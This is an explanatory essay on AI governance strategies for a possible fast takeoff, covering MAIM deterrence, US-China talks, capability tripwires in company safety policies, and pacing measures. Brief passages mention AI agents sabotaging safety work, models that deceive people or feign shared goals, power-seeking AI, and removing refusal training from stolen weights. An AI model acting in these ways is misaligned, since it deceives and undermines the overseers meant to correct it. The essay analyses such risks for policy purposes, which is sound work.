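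In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. These limits would be narrower than a general ban, since companies could still develop AI in other ways. They would also take effect well before AI reaches the capability at which Plan A would cap it.

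People who prefer a ban make fewer assumptions about how a takeoff would unfold. They don't need to know whether it would last two months or two years, because they intend to stop before it starts. But they still assume that AI has not yet reached the dangerous level and that the systems companies keep running could not reach it on their own. If the last step to superintelligence takes only two months, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, they have good reason to stop well short of expert-level AI.

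Plan A expects that even a well-run moratorium would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that researchers would learn less about alignment in the meantime because they would have only weaker AI to study and to help them. A supporter of Plan S can reply that its rules are simpler, so officials who know little about AI would be less likely to bungle them, and that every increase in capability under Plan A is another chance for something to go wrong. Plan A accepts both points. The choice depends on how long a US-China deal could hold, and on whether stronger AI would help alignment research more than it endangered everyone.

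The two positions are closer than they look, because the authors think the best version of Plan S would stop progress for several years and then resume it under an agreed plan. A ban with no terms for ending it leaves whoever is in power later to decide whether and how to resume, so it settles less of the course in advance than Plan A does.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Without an agreement, a state could also try to control the course of a takeoff by threatening to wreck any rival's attempt to start one. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Data Center Dynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* describes their proposal.

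MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither nuclear power could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but retaliation would come too late against a rival that had already built a superintelligence, so under MAIM states would sabotage the project while it was under way. They have a motive whether or not the rival can control the superintelligence, since the rival could use a controlled one to dominate them and an uncontrolled one could endanger everybody. If each leading power knows that the others would act, none should expect a bid for sole control of superintelligence to succeed.

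The possible responses form an escalation ladder. A state can begin by spying on the project, then pay or blackmail an insider to tamper with the model, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the buildings. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the ladder clear to each other beforehand. Suppose China had announced that it would answer a certain kind of secret training run with cyberattacks, and would use missiles only if the run continued. If an American data centre then failed, officials in Washington would know what had provoked the attack and how to avoid the next step. Without the announcement, they might mistake the attack for the start of a war.

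The three also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and letting rivals see enough of what goes on inside them to avoid false alarms. Alongside deterrence, they want states to track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, to keep the chips from terrorists.

The case for MAIM is that it doesn't require states to trust each other or wait for a treaty. Its proponents think it already describes relations between great powers, and that governments therefore need to maintain it and make it safer more than they need to create it. The lower steps also require few resources, and a cyberattack that delays a project by a month might be enough to bring the other side to negotiate.

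MAIM depends on a takeoff that outsiders can see coming and still interrupt. If five months pass between the first signs of acceleration and superintelligence, a rival has five months to notice the signs, confirm them, decide and attack. If the decisive part takes two months, a delay in noticing could use up most of the time. The project also has to stay in large data centres, since bombing one achieves little if the model is already running in twenty other places. Sabotage only delays a project, so the rival may have to repeat it against a target that is better defended each time.

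Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage restrains every state, including the one making it, whereas in Plan B the United States uses sabotage to extend its lead. In the story, cyberattacks give way to physical attacks, and by 2031 advisers are pressing the president to choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war. A state that was being sabotaged might find it hard to tell the two strategies apart. MAIM also leaves more undecided than Plan A, because it fixes what happens to a government that races but not whether or how the others should develop superintelligence.

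### What governments have agreed

No government has adopted any of these strategies, but the United States and China have begun to talk. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors.

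The two leaders met again in Washington in late September. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with talks scheduled for November. The White House's text gave no date for the channel to open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the text also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to disclose.

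Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thought a likely example was an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Such a channel could prevent one of the misunderstandings that MAIM's proponents worry about, but it would be used after something had gone wrong and would not slow AI development.

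On 10 or 11 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries' AI dialogue was under way. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange could help prepare for a treaty, because the two countries' inspectors cannot enforce a shared limit on capability unless they measure capability the same way.

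On 21 September, the presidents and prime ministers of more than 20 countries issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched with Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation of their most advanced models. They also asked United Nations members to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

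The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it does not specify the thresholds. It also does not directly propose a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Its signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Countries outside the race can help write standards and run inspections, but they cannot stop a takeoff that begins in an American or Chinese data centre.

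In Plan A's first year, the United States and China declare their chips, admit each other's inspectors and stop training new models. The terms they had made public by December 2026 included none of these steps. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which weakens the argument that it would welcome enforced parity.

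## Rules that take effect when a capability appears

A rule tied to a capability requires much less agreement than Plan A. Two governments that disagree about how a takeoff should go might still agree on what a company must do if its AI becomes able to help terrorists build a weapon. They would settle the rule now, and a company would have to follow it once its AI had that capability.

Companies published the first if-then commitments in late 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR that year, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest, through her, in Anthropic and OpenAI.

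### Karnofsky's weapons example

An if-then commitment needs a tripwire, a required protection, a test that shows whether a model is near the tripwire, and a duty to stop if the protection is missing. Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Someone with the right experience could make some of these weapons fairly cheaply, but few people have that experience, and very few of them want to commit mass murder. An AI model that could answer a beginner's questions and check photographs of the work as well as a human expert does would provide that expertise to anyone who could use the model.

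Karnofsky sets the tripwire at a model that would give a beginner a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10%.

The most direct test would be to give beginners the model and see whether they succeed, but that would be unsafe. Researchers could instead ask volunteers to carry out the hardest steps with a harmless organism. They could also have a human expert play the AI and advise volunteers by text message, then use the transcripts to write questions for a real model. In practice, most testing starts with something much easier, such as written questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may still be a poor adviser, so the testers have to try something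 harder.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls the hardest test that anyone could practicably run a "limit eval". To test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a limit eval might have it guide an amateur through a safe task that is just as difficult. If the model passes, no harder practicable test remains that could show it to be safe, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should act as though the model may well have the dangerous capability.

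The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Both protections are necessary because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. An outside team could try to bypass the safeguards and approve them only if it failed.

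A developer that cannot provide these protections is not allowed to release or even keep the model. Karnofsky expects the developer would therefore have to pause further development once tests showed the tripwire was close.

Companies have since acted on similar rules. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic maintains protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. These protections include software that screens conversations for dangerous content, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the software, and controls against theft.

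### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on a date

Suppose one legislator expects AI to reach the weapons tripwire next year and another expects it in 2050, if ever. Both can vote for the rule. The first thinks it will soon force companies to install strong protections, while the second thinks it will require little more of them than some testing. Karnofsky considers this one of the main attractions of if-then commitments.

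*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) proposed government policies that trigger automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. If AI advanced rapidly, strict requirements would take effect at once, and if progress slowed, the requirements would relax. For exceptionally capable systems, governments would have to be ready to license development, halt it, or require security good enough to resist other states' hackers. Until those regulations were complete, companies would publish detailed if-then commitments and let independent experts examine them.

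Karnofsky also regarded voluntary commitments as prototypes for regulation. He did not expect such commitments alone to stop companies from racing towards large profits. A commitment can include an escape clause that releases a company if a rival without similar rules is close to building a more capable model. This clause would be less necessary under a law that covered both companies.

These rules don't require agreement on when a capability will arrive, but companies still have to plan ahead. A company that expects to reach a tripwire in two years needs to start hiring security staff now. Anthropic said that several of its teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. Governments and companies also need to decide how large a safety margin to leave. Tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, so Bengio and colleagues want large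 margins.

Karnofsky reserves tripwires for threats that could plausibly cause tens of billions of dollars of damage and that are difficult to prepare for. AI that helped criminals commit fraud might not qualify, because banks would notice the first losses and improve their defences. A fast takeoff is a stronger candidate, since it might leave little time to learn from early damage.

### Tripwires for the takeoff itself

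Karnofsky proposes a tripwire for AI R&D that either of two conditions would trigger. The first is AI that can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at a similar total cost. The second is AI that dramatically speeds up progress compared with 2022–2024, by whatever means. Since a takeoff could bring many dangers at once, the protections have to be broad, and he suggests security against well-resourced spies, a plan for detecting AI that seeks power for itself, and a framework for regulation and international coordination. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that AI agents doing a company's research might sabotage its safety work, even if progress doesn't speed up.

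Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, also has two conditions, and Anthropic will consider the threshold met if either holds. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, AI's own contribution is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The normal rate means both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

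Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a company that, in an ordinary year, triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so the company would double its rate of progress by achieving that gain in one year. If its computing power still only tripled, its algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. On these figures, research on algorithms would have to go three times as fast for overall progress to double.

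The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. The lower one, "high", applies to AI as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and requires stronger security. The upper one, "critical", applies to a superhuman AI research scientist, or to AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI said that at this threshold it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two thresholds, one for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and one for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

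Anthropic has changed its threshold several times. The main changes, according to its log (Anthropic, 2026) and the one attached to the policy, are as follows.

| Version | What would count as dangerous automation |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | AI able to copy itself and survive independently; no separate threshold for AI research |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
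| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds: AI that fully automates entry-level AI research, and AI that dramatically accelerates the growth of effective computing power |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling must be in AI's overall capabilities; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that merely keeps progress from slowing does not count, however much it contributes |

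The required response has changed as well. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy attached specific lists of controls to each level of capability. Anthropic now plans to improve its security, monitor its AI development, test its models systematically for unwanted goals, and make its own staff better at defeating its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. It will also publish progress reports, which at least one independent expert will review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic describes the goals behind these plans as "no hard commitments".

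### Triggers based on level and triggers based on speed

Some of these thresholds depend on what AI can do, and others on how quickly it is improving. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, explains why a company might need both. He considers it dangerous for AI to make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. One warning sign he proposes is that the company has made three years' worth of progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the reason. Another is that it has made one year's worth in six months and AI is very likely the reason. A company that sees either sign would have to pause unless it had already adopted strong protections.

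Davidson's second warning sign is a test of capability. A company might choose ten research tasks and treat it as a warning when AI can do five of them on its own. The table shows when each warning would come under two hypothetical growth patterns. In the slow one, research speeds up steadily from its normal pace to three times that pace over four years. In the fast one, the same change takes four months, and research keeps accelerating afterwards. In both, AI can do five of the ten tasks by the time research has doubled in speed.

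| Event | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do five of the ten tasks | Month 24 | Month 2 |
| Company measures one year's progress in six months | Month 27 | Month 5 |
| Company measures three years' progress in 18 months | Month 33 | Month 8½ |
| Research reaches three times its normal speed | Month 48 | Month 4 |

Under slow growth, every warning comes more than a year before the danger. Under fast growth, both speed measurements come too late. By month 4, the company has spent 14 of the last 18 months at normal speed and four at an average of twice that speed, so it has made 22 months' progress, well short of the 36 that would set off the warning. The warning comes in month 8½, when research is already running at more than five times its normal speed. The capability test still leaves time to act, but only two months instead of two years.

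A capability test can also cause a false alarm. AI might be able to do half the tasks even though a shortage of chips for experiments kept research from speeding up by more than 20%. Davidson suggests the company pause anyway, lend the model to a few employees and measure how much more productive they become. If the company decided it was safe to continue, it would review the decision every month for six months and set a harder test.

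Anthropic's threshold is less cautious than Davidson's warning signs. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, Anthropic's example requires research on algorithms to go about three times as fast, which Davidson would already consider dangerous. However, Anthropic can act on progress it expects, before measurements confirm it.

An amended prospectus that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing on 10 November 2026 stated that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a document published a day earlier with Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, judged with some uncertainty that this model had not met it. The two statements are compatible because the document concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research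 is heading. Judging where research is heading requires a forecast, and if-then commitments were supposed to make forecasts less important. But a trigger that waits for evidence of acceleration may come too late in a fast takeoff, while one based on a forecast can come early enough.

Anthropic had finished at least one of its planned responses by then. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed its improved system for attacking its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would also delay the start of training for its next major model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and alignment work, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

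Anthropic is also trying a simpler rule, described in The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*. For 14 days after the company finishes training a new frontier model, nobody may use the model for research towards more powerful models, although safety research can continue. This rule needs no capability test, since the company knows when it has finished a model. The policy lists neither the delay nor the 14-day rule as a response to the threshold, so the most restrictive steps Anthropic announced that month appear to have been new decisions.

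### Vague thresholds and unspecified protections

Critics object that companies can interpret their thresholds however they like. Karnofsky himself complained in 2024 about phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which OpenAI used for help with weapons. Vague wording does little harm while models fail even easy tests, because they fall below the threshold under any interpretation. It matters more as models improve and companies have to choose an interpretation. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached its automated-research threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

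Karnofsky replies that developers should describe the limit eval alongside the threshold, so everyone can see how much capability they have in mind. He also expects early thresholds to contain mistakes, and thinks companies have to try them out to discover what works. Anthropic's rewordings partly fit this account. The July revision has a reasonable purpose, because if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at its present pace. But it also means a company could rely heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic conceded in the same revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

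The protections can be even less definite than the thresholds. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, described possible protections but let the company decide case by case which ones a capability required. Anthropic abandoned its lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid. For automated research, it now recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing their models. This would probably require something close to the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do.

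One reason not to specify every safeguard in advance is that some protect against many dangers. Karnofsky notes that a company can secure its weights without knowing whether a thief would want them for weapons, hacking or automated research. Asking a developer to argue that its safeguards are adequate also allows it to use better ones than anyone could have listed years earlier. Bengio and colleagues favour this approach but want governments to set the acceptable level of risk and assess the arguments with help from independent auditors. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another senior official normally decide whether the argument is good enough. Outside reviewers can publicly disagree but cannot stop them.

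### The time between the trigger and the harm

The hardest problem for these rules is that protections take time to build. Suppose a company needs 18 months to secure its models against foreign spies, and starts when AI can do five of Davidson's ten tasks. Under slow growth, the work begins in month 24 and finishes in month 42, six months before research reaches the dangerous speed. Under fast growth, it begins in month 2 and finishes in month 20, 16 months after research reaches that speed.

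The rule can still work in the fast case if the company stops before month 4 and waits. But nearly all the protection then comes from the duty to stop. Anthropic, for one, now promises to delay development only under certain conditions, such as having a clear lead over its competitors.

Supporters of these rules can answer that the tripwire should come earlier. Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer, so that a company has to act when tests suggest a dangerous capability is near. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add lower thresholds for automated research, which would be easier to measure and require less demanding protections. Before reaching any tripwire, a company could also build the protections that take the longest. Each of these changes has a downside if AI then improves slowly or never becomes dangerous.

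The right size for the buffer depends on how quickly AI could go from the tripwire to the danger. So although if-then commitments do not require a prediction of when a takeoff will begin, they still require an estimate of how fast it might be. That estimate can be rough, because whoever writes a rule only has to choose the fastest takeoff the rule should handle, not determine which speed is most likely.

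### Tripwires people might have written in 2020

Some advocates of a pause think AI has already crossed the tripwires that people would have chosen a few years ago. They suggest following those rules as if they had been adopted, an idea they call retroactive if-then commitments. In 2020, for example, someone might have written that companies must stop if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or come close. The advocates argue that companies should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary protections and the companies have put them in place. Ambiguous cases would still count, because the rule was meant to apply when a system looked potentially dangerous.

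Hindsight makes this exercise unreliable. Nobody made these commitments, and someone looking back can easily pick the tripwires that AI has crossed and forget others that people might equally have written. People in 2020 also knew less about which behaviour would be dangerous. Real tripwires can be set too low, as one was in Anthropic's first policy. In 2023 the company treated AI's ability to copy itself and survive independently as a reason for stronger protections. A year later it concluded that this ability, at the levels it had first considered, did not require those protections, and it made the threshold a checkpoint for further testing.

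That decision may have been correct, but a company that wanted to avoid an expensive duty could have given the same explanation. The retroactive argument is therefore more persuasive as a warning about how people revise tripwires than as a reason to obey rules that nobody wrote. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring companies to say in advance what evidence would justify raising a threshold, and by giving someone outside the company the power to refuse the change.

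## Preparing to slow down without deciding to

Whoever writes a tripwire has to decide now what a company must do once its AI crosses it. Some people think even this is too much to settle in advance, because nobody knows how sharply automated research will accelerate, how dangerous the results would be, or which response would work. They think governments should now build the means to slow AI research, but wait for better evidence before deciding whether to use them.

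Researchers read the existing evidence in opposite ways. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that held a workshop on the subject in July 2025, reports that some observers expect full automation while others see AI as one more software tool for researchers. Another year of measurement did not settle the disagreement. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend than their predecessors, while the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

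Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to choose later, with better information. Suppose there is a one in five chance that automated research becomes dangerous, that slowing down costs $10 billion in lost benefits, and that failing to slow down when the danger is real costs $100 billion. A government that commits now to slowing down loses $10 billion for certain, and one that commits never to slow down loses $20 billion on average. A government that spends $1 billion on the means to slow down, waits, and acts only if the danger turns out to be real loses $3 billion on average. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real ones if the evidence arrives in time and the government acts on it.

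### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to Fist and Khan, the signatories came from every leading American developer, and OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support. On the same day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

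In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

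A company can admit evaluators on its own, as Anthropic did when METR spent eleven weeks there. It can also slow itself down, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next major training run to January, but its rivals don't have to do the same. The signatories wanted tools that would let several companies or countries slow down together, which would require government involvement. The US-China dialogue under way by November could become the international effort they asked for, but Bessent described it as a way to exchange methods for testing models.

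### The Institute for Progress measures

Fist, Khan and their co-authors work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and their August report is largely a response to the letter. They found some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research, but found it harder to establish that automation would be dangerous, or that building the option to slow it down is the right answer. They also thought "pacing" was vague enough to cover many different policies.

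They therefore looked for low-regret measures, steps that cost little or pay for themselves even if no fast takeoff comes. The Institute for Progress set five criteria. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely
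- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies

The authors found 23 measures that they think pass, in seven areas. The table gives an example from each area and the main use it would have if research never accelerated.

| Area | Measures | Example | Use without a takeoff |
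|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies report serious incidents with models they use only internally | The government learns of accidents that companies can now keep quiet |
| State capacity | 3 | A larger government office for testing AI | Better tests for hacking and weapons risks |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines for a period of very rapid progress | Little beyond the practice of writing them |
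| Verification | 6 | Devices that show what kind of work a data centre is doing | Companies can check each other's safety promises |
| Resilience | 2 | Monitoring of travellers and wastewater for new pathogens | Earlier warning of natural epidemics |
| The US lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment | An advantage over China in ordinary competition |
| Diplomacy | 2 | Guidelines written jointly with China | Officials who already know each other in a crisis |

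To build state capacity, the authors want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, at least $84 million a year. An earlier proposal from the same think tank would have used that budget to employ 184 people. CAISI would post staff inside AI companies and report directly to a senior White House or cabinet official. If research suddenly accelerated at one company, someone who understood what was happening could tell the cabinet that week.

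Six of the measures concern verification, because rivals will not trust a limit they cannot check. A device attached to a data centre's power supply could indicate from the electricity use whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the computations to check that they matched what the owner had declared. None of this technology is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on it.

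To speed it up, the institute proposes a contest in which teams receive small clusters of AI chips and make mock agreements about how to use them. Teams win prizes by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team has broken one. The authors warn that without better tools, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, so pacing AI development could in practice mean pausing it.

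They also want CAISI to draft guidelines for very rapid progress, with input from companies and outside evaluators. The guidelines would set thresholds for unacceptable risk, specify how closely people must supervise automated research, and include plans for moving staff and computing power elsewhere.

The measures to extend the US lead are meant to give America more time to spend on safety without being overtaken. The authors estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and a lead of about eight months. Tighter export controls could raise that ratio above a hundred and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones might add another seven months. The authors think the lead could grow to more than two years in the best case.

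Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes the result as giving countries, especially the United States, more options. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies these measures would affect.

### Pacing as moving resources

If a slowdown became necessary, the institute would have companies redirect work rather than stop it. Once automated research passed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move researchers and chips away from the most dangerous research. Some would go to serving customers and developing applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The rest would go to making AI safer or strengthening society's defences.

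One example is Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability was a marked jump over earlier models. Automated research might produce a jump of that size every week or every day. Companies could slow that pace to one jump every few weeks and still be improving AI much faster than they do today. They would also keep earning money from customers, so they would lose less by complying with a slowdown than with a pause.

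But chips that serve customers could still be used for research. A company that broke the agreement could switch them back much faster than it could build a new data centre, so inspectors would have to monitor continuously what the chips were doing. The proposal also does not settle how the government would encourage the move, and leaves this to the guidelines. Even after research crossed a threshold, officials would only have to consider moving resources, which is much weaker than the duty to stop in Karnofsky's if-then commitments.

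### RAND's two strategies

RAND has applied the same thinking to national strategy. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy starts from seven American approaches to superintelligence. The United States could try to dominate, develop AI jointly with China, or coordinate informally while preparing for accidents. It could seek a verified global halt, or halt its own work and stop everyone else's, by force if necessary. It could let companies race, on the theory that competition produces safe products. If everything else failed, it could build hardened, self-sufficient settlements where some people might survive.

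The best approach depends on five things nobody knows:

- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
- whether countries can cooperate to hold AI back
- whether one country could gain a decisive lead
- whether a government could suppress a rival's programme, or its own companies'

RAND recommends spending money now so that the United States can still choose once the answers are clearer. The money would go to AI safety, methods for monitoring computing power and verifying agreements, helping security agencies use AI, and emergency plans. Clark thinks American policy currently resembles the last of the seven approaches, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes or seatbelts.

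Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, are less hopeful about ways to slow AI development. Their strategy, also published by RAND, aims neither to win the race to advanced AI nor to restrict the pace of development. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says governments have limited ability to influence the technology and cannot see far ahead. He compares the transition to shooting the rapids, where surviving is a large part of the race.

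The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s each superpower feared that the other might destroy its weapons in a surprise attack, which put pressure on leaders to fire first. By the late 1960s enough weapons would have survived an attack that leaders could wait before responding, and crises became less tense. A country whose power grid, hospitals and armed forces could withstand AI-enabled attacks might be in a similar position. If it learned that a rival was three months ahead, it would have less reason to bomb the rival's data centres at once. The comparison is weaker if the rival is about to build a superintelligence, since defences that hold against today's AI might not withstand a superintelligence.

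The two strategies are meant to keep different options open. Under Freedom of Action, the United States would pay for the tools needed for a future halt, even though it might never order one. Frelinger and Mueller would instead spend the money on surviving whatever happens.

### Three questions and eight worlds

Comparing possible futures makes the case for keeping options open easier to see. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay republished by the website Kritik Bakis, describes eight possible worlds based on three yes-or-no questions: whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals will find breakthroughs hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The table shows the policies suggested for the four worlds in which superintelligence is possible.

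| | Breakthroughs are hard to copy | Breakthroughs are easy to copy |
|---|---|---|
| China is racing | Perhaps a new Manhattan Project; the strictest export controls the government can enforce; possibly an agreement with China on mutual restraint | Defences against AI-enabled attacks; continued work at the frontier; cooperation to keep AI from terrorists and rogue states |
| China is not racing | Slower development at home so that safety can keep up; secure access for allies | Either hold back or use a brief lead to build defences; spread American systems abroad before China spreads its own |

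A policy that suits one scenario can do harm in another. If breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is not racing, the United States can slow down alone without much risk to its lead. But if China is racing and can copy quickly, slowing down alone may only give up that lead. Governments also help determine which scenario they face, since tighter export controls make copying harder and news of an American breakthrough could make China start racing.

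Three questions are manageable, but RAND's five uncertainties would give 32 worlds even if each had only two possible answers. No government could write a separate strategy for each world, so it makes sense to look for measures that help in most of them. The essay's candidates include computing power, energy, scientific research, risk management and alliances.

### A plan or a playbook

Karnofsky made a related distinction between a plan and a playbook in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He thinks people need a plan when doing nothing would certainly fail and several things all have to go right, as when starting a company. He thinks AI is different because people have a reasonable chance of avoiding disaster even without much more effort. He therefore prefers a playbook, a set of separate "plays" that each improve the odds even if people neglect the others. His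 four plays are alignment research, standards backed by monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and better information security. For example, if better security makes stealing a model take six months longer, that time is useful whether or not the standards work.

People who prefer a plan can reject either half of this argument. Plan A's supporters think the default outcome is much worse and that the plan's measures are dangerous when adopted separately. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, also see important measures as interdependent. They argue that people can keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI only if the major powers have a stable security arrangement that makes it possible to build the necessary institutions.

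Among the Institute for Progress measures, monitoring wastewater for new viruses is a play, because it is useful whatever else happens. The verification devices are closer to part of a plan, because they do little to slow a takeoff unless governments also agree on a limit and decide to enforce it.

### A brake that nobody has agreed to use

The decision to slow down may never come. If a company continues past its own tripwire, others can accuse it of breaking a promise, but they can't say the same of a president who has the means to slow AI development and doesn't use them. There will always be a reason to wait another month for better evidence, and the companies earning the most from faster research will probably offer such reasons.

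In the earlier example, a government that could be relied on to use its brake lost $3 billion on average. If it would use the brake in only half of the cases where it was needed, its average loss would rise to $12 billion, more than the $10 billion from committing at the start. On these figures, keeping the option open is better only if the government would use the brake more than about 61% of the time when needed. A commitment that might be broken would look worse too, but people who want to keep the option open still have to explain why a future government would act.

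The Institute for Progress deliberately left this open. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* does not recommend that the government or companies commit to any particular guidelines, and it does not claim that automated research already justifies putting such guidelines into effect. Fist, Khan and colleagues are also not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they could hardly ask Congress to commit to it.

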